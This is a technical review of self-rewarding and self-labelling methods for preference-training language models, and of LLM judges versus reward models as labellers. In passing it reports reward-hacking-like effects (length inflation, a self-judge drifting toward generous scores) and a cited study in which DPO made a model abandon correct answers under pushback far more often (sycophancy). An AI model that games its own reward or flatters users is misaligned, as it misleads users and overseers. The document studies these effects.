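A policy that can rank its own responses might not need any more gold labels. It could generate several responses to a prompt, pick the best and the worst, train on that pair, and repeat the process with better responses and perhaps better rankings. Since 2024, several research groups have built methods that use outside labels only to prepare a starting model, which then labels its own training data. Most of the improvement comes in the first two or three rounds, after which results tend to level off or get worse.

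A *round* is a coarser version of the usual training loop. The policy labels several thousand pairs at the start, and these labels stay fixed while DPO trains on them. The policy labels each pair either by answering a grading prompt or by comparing the responses' implicit rewards.

### Grading by prompt

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the version with a grading prompt. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a model assess responses that people had already ranked, and kept the assessments that matched the human order. Each round then ran as follows:

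1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy grades every response three times, awarding up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The average is the response's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

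The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two, but the policy did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics. Its method has the policy judge individual steps of a solution instead.

The method still relied partly on outside judgement, because Yuan and colleagues used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. They also didn't correct their win rates for response length, which can make a big difference. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The average response almost doubled in length, and the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-controlled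 win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a length safeguard and explicit training in judging. The method chooses the shortest response among those with scores near the top and rejects the longest among those near the bottom. To learn judging, the policy compares pairs of its own written gradings of the same response and decides which is more accurate. The best and worst gradings form a preference pair, and DPO trains on these pairs alongside the response pairs.

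Four rounds of self-labelling with judge training raised an 8B Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate from 25.5% to 39.4%. It reached 35.5% without judge training but with the same length safeguard, so most of the gain came from ordinary self-labelling.

There is less evidence that the judge became more accurate. One test used pairs that the policy had picked as its best and worst of seven responses. Judge training raised agreement with GPT-4 by up to 7 points in the early rounds, but by round four agreement was 64.5% with judge training and 64.4% without it. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled first, agreement was 57.4% with judge training and 53.0% without it, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be noise.

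Judge training also strengthened the model's bias toward high scores. When comparing two gradings with different scores, the model preferred the more generous one 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. After two rounds, its average score had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good responses apart. The last two rounds trained only on pairs of responses.

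### Ranking by implicit reward

DICE, the method from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, starts with a policy that has already had one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, which the paper calls human preference data despite its GPT-4 labels. In round $t$, the current policy is $\pi_{t-1}$ and its predecessor is $\pi_{t-2}$. The steps are:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
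2. Each response $y$ gets the score
$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|,$$
where $|y|$ is its length in characters.
3. A random search finds the penalty $\alpha$ that makes chosen and rejected responses about equally long on average.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a pair.
5. DPO trains the policy on a mixture of these pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback, with $\pi_{t-1}$ as the reference.

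The experiments compared DICE with a prompted judge and with more DPO on the old UltraFeedback pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, at the start and after one and two rounds:

| Source of labels | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward (DICE) | 12.7 → 19.0 → 20.7 | 18.2 → 25.1 → 27.6 |
| Prompted judge | 12.7 → 15.4 → 14.1 | 18.2 → 20.3 → 21.8 |
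| Old pairs only | 12.7 → 13.4 → 5.0 | 18.2 → 20.2 → 21.0 |

The developers chose $\beta$ by its AlpacaEval 2 score, so these results may be slightly inflated. But DICE also raised scores on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 10.2% to 18.5% for Zephyr and from 22.3% to 39.1% for Llama.

The safeguards explain much of DICE's success. The table below gives the win rate for Zephyr after one round, with and without each of them:

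| | No UltraFeedback pairs | Half UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Length penalty | 18.9 | 19.0 |

Without the length penalty or the replay of old pairs, the implicit reward did worse than the prompted judge, and chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. The length penalty alone recovered almost all of the gain. Replaying old pairs as well added very little in this round, though it could matter more in later ones. A half-and-half mixture also gives the policy one externally labelled pair for every self-labelled one, whereas the self-discriminator in the D2PO experiments had at least 16 silver pairs for every gold one.

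### Is the implicit reward especially good on its own responses?

One result from the DICE experiments seems to contradict the case for using explicit reward models on a policy's own responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs written by the Zephyr policy. An explicit reward model with the same starting model and training data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%.

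This test favors the implicit reward because the 500 pairs came from DICE's own training set. Each pair in that set consists of the best and worst of 16 responses according to the implicit reward, after the length penalty. In most pairs, the two responses therefore have very different implicit rewards, and a scorer is usually more accurate when its scores differ widely. The pairs were not chosen to have large score differences under the explicit reward models. A fair test would use randomly chosen pairs of responses, or build a separate set of pairs for each discriminator from the responses it scores highest and lowest.

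The figure is still a useful estimate of how accurate DICE's labels are. If GPT-4o's judgments are correct, about 30% of the self-made labels in the first round were wrong.

### How a wrong label reinforces itself

Suppose that response B is better, but the policy's implicit reward puts response A ahead by a margin of $u = 0.2$. For a small step, a DPO update with A marked as chosen increases this margin by approximately $c\,\sigma(-u)$, where $c$ depends on the learning rate, on $\beta$, and on how differently the two responses affect the model's weights. With $c = 0.5$, repeated updates on this pair have the following effect:

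| Updates with the wrong label | Margin in favour of A | Probability that A is better, according to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

At the start, one update with the correct label would have put B ahead, with a margin of −0.07. After three wrong updates, it takes three correct ones to put B ahead.

Updates with the same wrong label never bring the margin to a stable value. If A wins with probability $q$, the DPO loss on the pair is lowest at a margin of

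$$u^* = \log \frac{q}{1-q},$$

as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives. For $q = 0.9$, this is 2.2. A self-discriminator that always declares A the winner sets $q$ to 1, and no finite margin is then large enough.

Now suppose the policy used its own probability of 0.55 as a soft label instead of rounding it up to 1. The best margin would be $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$, which is already the policy's margin, so the update would change nothing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the general result that a policy is already the best policy for its own implicit reward, given the same reference and KL penalty. With a fixed reference, a self-discriminator therefore changes the policy only because it turns uncertain preferences into definite labels.

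Training a model on its own labels can still help, because the policy's responses share features, and training on one pair affects its margin on others. If most labels on similar pairs are correct and the mistakes are scattered, the correct labels can outweigh them. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out. A preference for long responses, for example, produces wrong labels that all push the policy toward longer responses, which is why these methods need a length correction so badly.

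Some self-training methods skip uncertain labels. *DeDPO* (2026), which trains image generators, describes a version from image classification that ignores examples with a predicted probability close to 0.5. Such a filter could remove the pair above while its probability is 0.55, but it would keep the pair once the policy had become confident in the wrong label.

### What changes when the reference is reset

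DICE makes the current policy the new reference at the start of each round. The two are then identical, so the margin in the DPO loss returns to zero for every pair, but the policy keeps what it has learned. In the example, the next wrong update would add 0.25 to A's lead instead of 0.16. After three more updates, A's total lead over B relative to the original reference would be 1.46, compared with 1.22 without the reset.

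Resetting also weakens the KL penalty's hold on the policy, because the penalty now measures distance from the previous round's policy. If the reward stayed the same and each round reached its optimum, $T$ rounds would lead to

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A single round with penalty $\beta/T$ would give the same result as $T$ rounds with penalty $\beta$. Three rounds therefore allow as much movement from the starting policy as one round with a third of the penalty.

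The labels need a different reference from the loss, because the loss uses the current policy as its reference, and comparing that policy with itself would make every implicit reward zero. DICE scores responses by comparing the last two policies, so the scores measure what the latest round of training changed. In the first round, that is the effect of DPO on UltraFeedback. In the second, it is the effect of the first round, including its wrong labels. Replaying UltraFeedback pairs in each round therefore also keeps some externally labelled information in the next round's scores.

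Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated rounds with resets can be stable. To simplify the analysis, they use a response's log-probability as its reward instead of its implicit reward. The best policy for each round is then the current probabilities raised to a power greater than one and rescaled to sum to one. For example, if two possible responses have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and each round squares them, the first response's probability rises to 0.69 and then to 0.84. Fu and colleagues show that the influence of the starting policy's lack of confidence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

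In this theory, a policy succeeds on a prompt if it gives its own most probable response a probability above one half, even if that response is wrong. The theorem helps explain why self-labelling can stabilize, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting responses are good.

### Agreement between successive rounds

Without gold labels, a policy can't check directly whether its labels are correct, but it can check whether they are stable. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use the stability of the labels to decide how strongly to train on them. Each round, the current policy and its predecessor both rank five responses to every prompt by implicit reward, with the original model as the reference. CREAM then calculates a consistency rate $C$, the average share of response pairs that the two rankings put in the same order. The loss on a pair is

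$$-C \log \sigma(u) - (1-C)\log \sigma(-u),$$

where $u$ is the margin in favour of the chosen response. This is a soft label of $C$, so the best margin is $\log(C/(1-C))$. In the Llama 3 experiments, $C$ was 0.73 in one round and 0.92 in the next, which gives best margins of 1.0 and 2.4. A wrong label can still increase the margin, but only up to this limit.

The experiments used models with about 7B parameters and measured accuracy on five tests of science questions, social reasoning and maths. The table gives the average for Llama 3, in percent:

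| Rounds of self-labelling | Plain implicit reward | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

Plain self-labelling peaks after one round and then loses more than 12 points, while CREAM peaks after three rounds and loses only one point by the fifth. The starting policy had been fine-tuned on good answers but not on preferences, so its implicit reward contained less information about preferences than DICE's. This may be why the plain method gained so little.

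CREAM worked less well on a weaker model. For Llama 2, plain self-labelling lowered the average test score from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. Using labels from an outside reward model instead, with help from the answers in the tests' training sets, raised it to 59.4%. CREAM therefore prevented the decline but produced little of the improvement possible with better labels.

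Labels can also be stable but wrong, as when a policy always ranks the longer response higher. CREAM averages $C$ over all prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same soft label, including pairs on which the two rankings completely disagree. When successive policies become more alike, $C$ rises and the limit on the margin loosens, whether or not the labels have improved.

### Agreement between the two ways of judging

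Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with ordinary self-rewarding and compared two ways the policy can label its own pairs, prompted grading and its implicit reward. The two methods gave different labels to about 50% of newly generated pairs in each of the three rounds.

A disagreement rate of 50% is the same as for two coin tosses, and if the two judges' errors are independent, it means that at least one judge is no better than chance. That judge seems to have been the prompted one, which was right only about half the time on RewardBench. The implicit reward was more accurate.

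The proposed remedy, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), asks both judges to label each pair at every training step. When one judge is confident, an additional loss pulls the other towards its prediction. DPO trains only on pairs where they agree. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, were:

| Discriminator | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
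| Implicit reward | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Outside reward model | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Both internal judges (SCIR) | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 |

Agreement makes a label more reliable only if both judges know something. Suppose their accuracies are $a$ and $b$ and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right with probability

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}.$$

If two judges make independent errors and have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6, the labels they agree on have an accuracy of 0.78. If the second judge is at chance, the accuracy is 0.7, no better than using the first judge alone. SCIR therefore has to improve the weaker judge as well as filter the labels. This makes their errors less independent, because each judge learns from the other, and they could end up making the same mistakes.

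Tests on RewardBench suggest that this didn't happen to any serious extent. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the pairs where the two judges agreed rose from round to round with SCIR and fell gradually without it. It's less clear which part of the method is responsible for the improvement. Removing the consistency loss from the third round on Mistral-7B reduced the win rate from 24.9% to 22.7%, and removing the selection of agreed pairs reduced it to 22.4%. Both versions still did considerably better than the round-two model.

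### Training a judge on its own verdicts

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies self-labelling to an LLM judge instead of a policy. The judge compares the same two responses eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 or −1. ConsistRM adds the average verdict to the average of the pair's labels from earlier in training. It uses the sign of the sum as the new label and skips the pair if the sum is zero. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the label, with a small bonus for written reasoning that resembles the judge's other explanations.

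The history makes labels slow to change. If every earlier label favoured A, the new label can't switch to B even if all eight new verdicts favour B, because the sum is then zero. This protects a correct label from a bad batch of verdicts, but it also makes an early mistake hard to correct.

In the experiments, label accuracy rose from 80.3% to 91.5% during training. An 8B Qwen3 judge improved from 70.9% to 73.5% on average across five reward-model benchmarks, compared with 72.5% when trained on human labels. Without the history, the judge scored 70.4%, slightly worse than before training.

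ConsistRM also provides a rare direct test of whether wrong self-made labels do harm. About 9.5% of the labels were wrong late in training. When Liang and colleagues removed these and retrained, the average was practically unchanged at 73.3%. This error rate seems tolerable, but it is only a third of the rate implied by the DICE test.

Liang and colleagues still used human labels to remove training pairs that the untrained judge got right in all eight attempts. The judge also had an easier task than a self-discriminator, because its training pairs came from a dataset that didn't change as it learned.

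### How many rounds help?

In experiments that used length-controlled scores or objective tests, the gains mostly lasted between one and four rounds. Plain self-labelling often peaks after the first round, as it did with the prompted judge in the SCIR experiments and the implicit reward in the CREAM experiments. Methods with better safeguards keep improving for longer. DICE did not continue to improve beyond three rounds, and CREAM peaked at the third. Meta-Rewarding was still improving in its fourth and final round, and SCIR in its third and final round, though SCIR gained only 0.2 points in that round on the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct.

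Wrong labels are only one reason for the limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* that chosen and rejected responses become more alike over the rounds. The gap between their scores from an outside judge shrank to a ninth of its original size. Even a correct label then teaches the policy little, because the updates that raise the probability of one response and lower that of a near-copy almost cancel out. In the worked example, this corresponds to a very small $c$.

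One solution is to keep the chosen and rejected responses from becoming too similar. The rejected response can come from the original model if that model wrote the lowest-scoring one, and the chosen response can come from a temporary model that has trained for one more round. With similar computation, an 8B Llama model trained this way reached a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

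Repeated training on a model's own output can also stop helping when something more reliable than the model checks the output. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds of STaR and ReST-EM, two older methods that keep only solutions with a correct final answer, on a 1.5B model answering medical questions. With both methods, accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because the model overfitted to easy questions. Collecting more difficult examples kept accuracy rising for all five rounds, but each round added less than the one before. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model that learns to restructure formal proofs made most of its progress in the first two or three rounds. Its developers think the model had learned the most common and useful changes by then, and later rounds mainly offered narrower or noisier examples.

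## When is an outside LLM judge a better labeller than a reward model?

Self-labelling tends to stall after a few rounds, so developers often get labels from a model outside the training loop. A general-purpose LLM judge suits a developer who has no gold labels for training a reward model, or whose criteria are easy to write down and likely to change. A trained reward model costs much less per label, and new gold labels can keep it accurate as the policy changes. Only one report directly compares the policies the two produce, and it favours the judge but gives no figures. Better evidence suggests that the choice of responses to compare often matters more than the choice of labeller.

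### How judges replaced reward models

In 2023, Lee and colleagues replaced human annotators with a language model and mostly used its labels to train an explicit reward model. Guo and colleagues dropped the reward model in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). Their LLM judge compared each new pair of responses from the current policy, and they trained the policy on the result immediately. They could also change the judge's criteria by editing its prompt, whereas a reward model would have needed new training data.

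UltraFeedback, the dataset used in many of the experiments described so far, is also an offline labelling method. It samples four responses to each prompt from a varied pool of models and has a judge rate them. The highest-rated response becomes the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one.

### How current open recipes label pairs

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes an updated version of UltraFeedback. GPT-4o rates each of four responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the average rating determines the label. Most of the responses come from other models, but some pairs include one from the model about to be trained. Adding those pairs improved the final policy.

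The developers also compared five judges by having each label the same 10,000 prompts and training a policy on each judge's labels. The average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 for Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 for GPT-4o, with Llama 3.1 405B at 57.2. Differences this small may be mostly noise. Melikidze and colleagues, using a similar starting model, found that their average score had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points when they changed only the random seed of a DPO run.

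*Olmo 3* (2025) describes different labelling recipes for two kinds of model, and the recipe for the reasoning model used no judge. Qwen3 32B generated every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. This was partly because few openly available models showed their reasoning, so there was no varied pool for a judge to choose from. Further fine-tuning on the 32B model's responses alone made the policy worse, but DPO on the pairs raised its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 69.6% to 74.6%. DPO also lowered some other scores, including MATH from 94.4% to 92.4%.

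For the ordinary chat model, the developers combined 125,000 such pairs with 125,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.1, and found that the two kinds complemented each other. At first, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, and updating the pool of models did not improve the policy and sometimes made it worse. The final version uses 23 models of widely varying ability and takes the size of the quality gap into account.

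*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on the judge-free Olmo 3 reasoning pairs. At first, DPO made the model less accurate. The developers fixed this without changing any labels, by switching off two mechanisms that spread work evenly across the parts of the network. A bad result after preference training therefore does not always mean that the labels were bad.

### How ActiveUltraFeedback's judge assigns scores

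The most detailed public tests of a judge's design come from ActiveUltraFeedback, the method of Melikidze and colleagues. Their judge is Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model that rates the same four qualities as in Tulu 3. They compared its averaging of digit probabilities with three other ways of producing a score, on 60,829 pairs. The win rate is how often the judge scored the preferred response higher:

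| How the judge produces a score | Win rate (%) | Ties (%) | Unreadable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over digit probabilities | 76.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Single digit | 75.4 | 14.7 | 275 |
| Average over digit probabilities, after written reasoning | 73.5 | 11.3 | 120 |
| Single digit, after written reasoning | 73.4 | 12.1 | 20,181 |

The win rates are hard to interpret because they don't seem to follow their published definition, which counts a tie as a failure. Under that definition, the single digit would put the wrong response ahead in only 10% of pairs, compared with 23% for the average. Averaging would then nearly always break ties in favour of the wrong response, which is implausible, so the win rates probably leave ties out. Averaging has clearer support from a separate test on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, where it scored 74.4%, compared with 69.8% for taking the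 most probable digit.

Written reasoning made the judge worse here by making it too certain. In 88% of pairs, the judge put essentially all the probability on one digit for every quality of both responses, which left nothing to average. Reasoning also slowed labelling from about 12,000 samples an hour to about 800. These results apply to short ratings of existing responses, not to reasoning judges in long training runs.

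### A reward model that scored higher but labelled worse

Melikidze and colleagues also considered replacing the judge with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. It scored 83.9%, 9.5 points above the judge. But policies trained on labels from its scores were significantly worse, so they kept the judge. They report this in one sentence about early experiments and don't say how large the drop was or which pairs they labelled.

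The scale of the scores is unlikely to be the cause. The judge's scores range from 1 to 5 while a reward model's can be any number, but DPO uses only the order of the two responses. Ties don't explain much either. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, and the two labellers scored similarly on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests answers of equal quality (81.2% for Skywork and 83.3% for the judge).

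The way the experiment selected pairs is a more promising explanation. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one response in every 30. If a developer picks two of the 30 at random, the overrated response turns up in about 7% of pairs. If the developer instead takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, the overrated response turns up in every pair. A labeller can therefore do well on a benchmark and still produce poor training data when the developer uses its scores to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. An LLM judge has the same problem, but its mistakes may be less extreme because its scores can't go above 5.

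In ActiveUltraFeedback, the model that chooses pairs is built on a smaller Skywork reward model. If a Skywork model also labelled the pairs, the two could make the same mistakes, and the labels would then do less to correct the first model's bad predictions.

The evaluation may also have favoured the judge. One of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, also uses an LLM judge, and it showed by far the largest gains. Labels from a similar judge could teach a policy to produce responses that such judges rate highly, which would be a form of preference leakage.

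One could test these explanations by having both labellers label the same randomly chosen pairs and training a policy on each set of labels. If Skywork's labels still gave a worse policy, pair selection couldn't be the cause. Until someone does this, the result is a good reason to test a reward model before using it as a labeller, but not a reason to rule reward models out.

### The choice of pairs matters more than the choice of judge

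In the main experiments, Melikidze and colleagues kept the judge fixed and varied which two of 30 models' responses formed a pair. Some of the methods select responses that differ as much as possible in predicted quality. Others look for the best responses, so both members of a pair tend to be good. The table shows the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses in judge score, and the gain in points for an 8B policy on four benchmarks and for a separate reward model on RewardBench 2:

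| How the pair is selected | Responses judged per prompt | Difference in judge score | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback method | 4 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Two predicted to be good (DTS) | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Predicted best and worst (DRTS) | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
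| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With the same judge, the policy's gain ranges from 2.3 to 12.7 points, whereas results for the five judges in the Tulu 3 comparison differed by only 0.7 points. The policy gains little from pairs in which both responses are good, even though the chosen responses in those pairs are among the best in the table.

The method in the last row uses no judge and produced the best policy. Much of its lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained slightly more, with an average gain of 8.3 points against 7.7. The judge-free pairs were also by far the worst training data for a reward model, probably because they all come from the same two models. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, they trained a worse policy than random pairs labelled by the judge.

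If a policy generates both responses itself, they are often similar in quality, and a wide gap is rare unless it samples many times. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest models together, the gain was 9.0 points.

### Delta learning, or labels without a judge

The judge-free method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the *delta*) even when both are worse than what the policy could write itself.

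The first test used a simple measure, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, and the policy turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. The policy had learned the direction of the difference within each pair and moved past the number of headings in the preferred responses.

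For the main test, they took the 271,000 prompts behind the Tulu 3 preference data and replaced both the strong response-writing models and the GPT-4o judge. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. The table shows the average score on 11 benchmarks after training the same 8B starting model:

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
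| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data, labelled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The model that wrote the chosen responses in the best set scores 57.5, about the same as the starting model. Generating the data with the 3B model took about 6% of the original computation. The recipe also matched the original judged data for OLMo 2 7B, scoring 55.0 against 54.8.

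Geng and colleagues explain this with a proof for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on how close that direction is to the correct one. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and the models that supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training pushes the student along the difference between these two models, which has a component of $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ in the correct direction. This component is positive whenever the model that supplies the chosen labels is better, even if both are bad. The rest of the difference is noise, which does serious harm only if it lines up with the student's own errors. That rarely happens by chance in a space with many dimensions.

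### How much does label quality matter?

To isolate the effect of the labels, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the policy trained on the size rule's labels. Most of the shortfall came from AlpacaEval 2, perhaps because GPT-4o's labels led to longer responses, which that benchmark penalises.

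If one response in each pair is really better, exactly one labeller is wrong whenever the two disagree. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 19.5%, so at least one of them mislabelled 9.75% of the pairs or more. That many mistakes evidently did little harm to the policy. Wrong labels did similarly little harm to the ConsistRM judge.

The size of the quality gap had a clearer effect. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate samples of the responses on a five-point scale. Policies improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once they were as good as the policy's own. Training on pairs in which the 72B model's response was chosen over the 32B or 14B model's left the policy worse than it was with no preference training, possibly because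 DPO lowered the probability of two good responses at once.

The choice of labeller still matters. The size rule is right on average because the larger model is better at most tasks and its mistakes are probably scattered across prompts, but it fails where the larger model is worse. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B model to talk into harmful answers, and the policy trained to prefer its responses resisted such attempts 74.7% of the time, down from 90.1% before training. The original Tulu 3 data lowered this figure less, to 79.1%.

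### What a policy can learn from two fixed models

A fixed pair of models gives a policy an easy shortcut, because it can learn which model wrote a response instead of which response is better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single stylistic feature, such as bullet points, predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones, independently for each prompt, its accuracy is

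$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, gives the right label for 75% of pairs. More data from the same two models doesn't make this shortcut less accurate. With many models, one that often uses bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so bullet points predict the label less well.

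Curci and colleagues found that the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55% of pairs in a dataset that used many models and an LLM judge. They also found that, for one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly distinguished one model's answers to maths problems from the other's.

The single-pair datasets also produced worse policies. The judged dataset raised a 1B OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while single-pair datasets with the same prompts lowered it by 0.1 on average. Yet policies trained on the single-pair data became much better at separating chosen from rejected responses, which suggests that they learned the shortcut.

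This comparison changes the responses as well as the labels, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed. Curci and colleagues therefore tried nine models without a judge, using benchmark scores to decide which model should write the chosen response. Three of the four policies did better than with a single pair, but all the gains were well below those from the judged data. The remaining difference could come from the judge or from better responses.

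It is unclear why delta learning failed here when it had matched judged data in the earlier study. It succeeded there and in ActiveUltraFeedback with 7B and 8B models that had not yet had preference training. Curci and colleagues mostly trained finished chat models, plus the 1B model. Model size and prior training could each matter, but nobody has tested them separately.

Benchmarks can also miss behaviour that a policy has learned. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual questions and then told them that their correct answers were wrong. The 7B Olmo 3 chat model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. After training only on the pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, it gave in 35% of the time. Training only on the pairs labelled by GPT-4.1 produced less than half the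 increase that the full dataset did.

The larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the policy learned this difference from responses that contain no obvious examples of giving in. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the policy gave in only 0.6% of the time. Filtering out suspicious pairs barely helped, because the signal was spread across the whole dataset. A judge that picks the best responses from many models reduces the problem, because the chosen responses no longer all come from one model. Some of the problem remains, because more capable models win more often and also tend to give in more.

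### What a judge costs

The number of judge calls depends on whether the judge scores responses singly or compares them. For $N$ responses to a prompt, single scores take $N$ calls, or $4N$ if the judge rates four qualities separately. Comparing every response with every other takes $N(N-1)/2$ calls, and asking in both orders to cancel position bias doubles that. For a thousand prompts, this gives:

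| Responses per prompt | One score each | Four ratings each | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 28,000 | 56,000 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 435,000 | 870,000 |

Direct comparison is the cheaper method for two responses, even though each call has to include both. It is far more expensive for 30, but a developer rarely needs the full ranking. If the judge's preferences are consistent, 43 comparisons are enough to find the best and worst of 30. Running each comparison in both orders brings the total to 86,000 calls per thousand prompts.

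Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for Tulu 3 cost about $10,000. Spread over the 8B model's 271,000 pairs, that is about 3.7 cents a pair. The usual estimate for a model's label is under a cent, and the cost here is probably higher because each pair needs up to 16 ratings.

Generating the responses can take as much compute as judging them. For roughly 60,000 prompts, Melikidze and colleagues used about 600 GPU hours to generate 30 responses to each and another 600 to rate them all. Rating only the two selected responses would take about 40 GPU hours, but the system would still have to generate all 30.

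The Qwen judge needs roughly 11 times as much computation as an explicit 8B reward model, because it uses about 22 billion of its parameters for each token and processes each response four times, while the reward model processes it once. This difference matters most in on-policy training. A developer can also combine the two by using a judge to produce a few thousand gold labels and training a reward model on them to label the rest, much as Singhal and colleagues did in their chat experiments.

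## Does a more accurate discriminator produce a better policy?

More accurate labels clearly help when the existing ones are close to random. Above that level, equally accurate discriminators can produce quite different policies, and a more accurate discriminator can produce a worse policy, as the Skywork reward model did in the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments. Label accuracy doesn't measure whether the errors all favour the same kind of response. It also ignores how far apart the scores are, which matters in reinforcement learning but much less in DPO.

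### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose one response in a pair is certainly better, but a discriminator gets each label wrong with probability $e$, whatever the responses contain. The better response then wins a share $1-e$ of the labels, so the best margin under the DPO loss falls from infinity to

$$\log\frac{1-e}{e},$$

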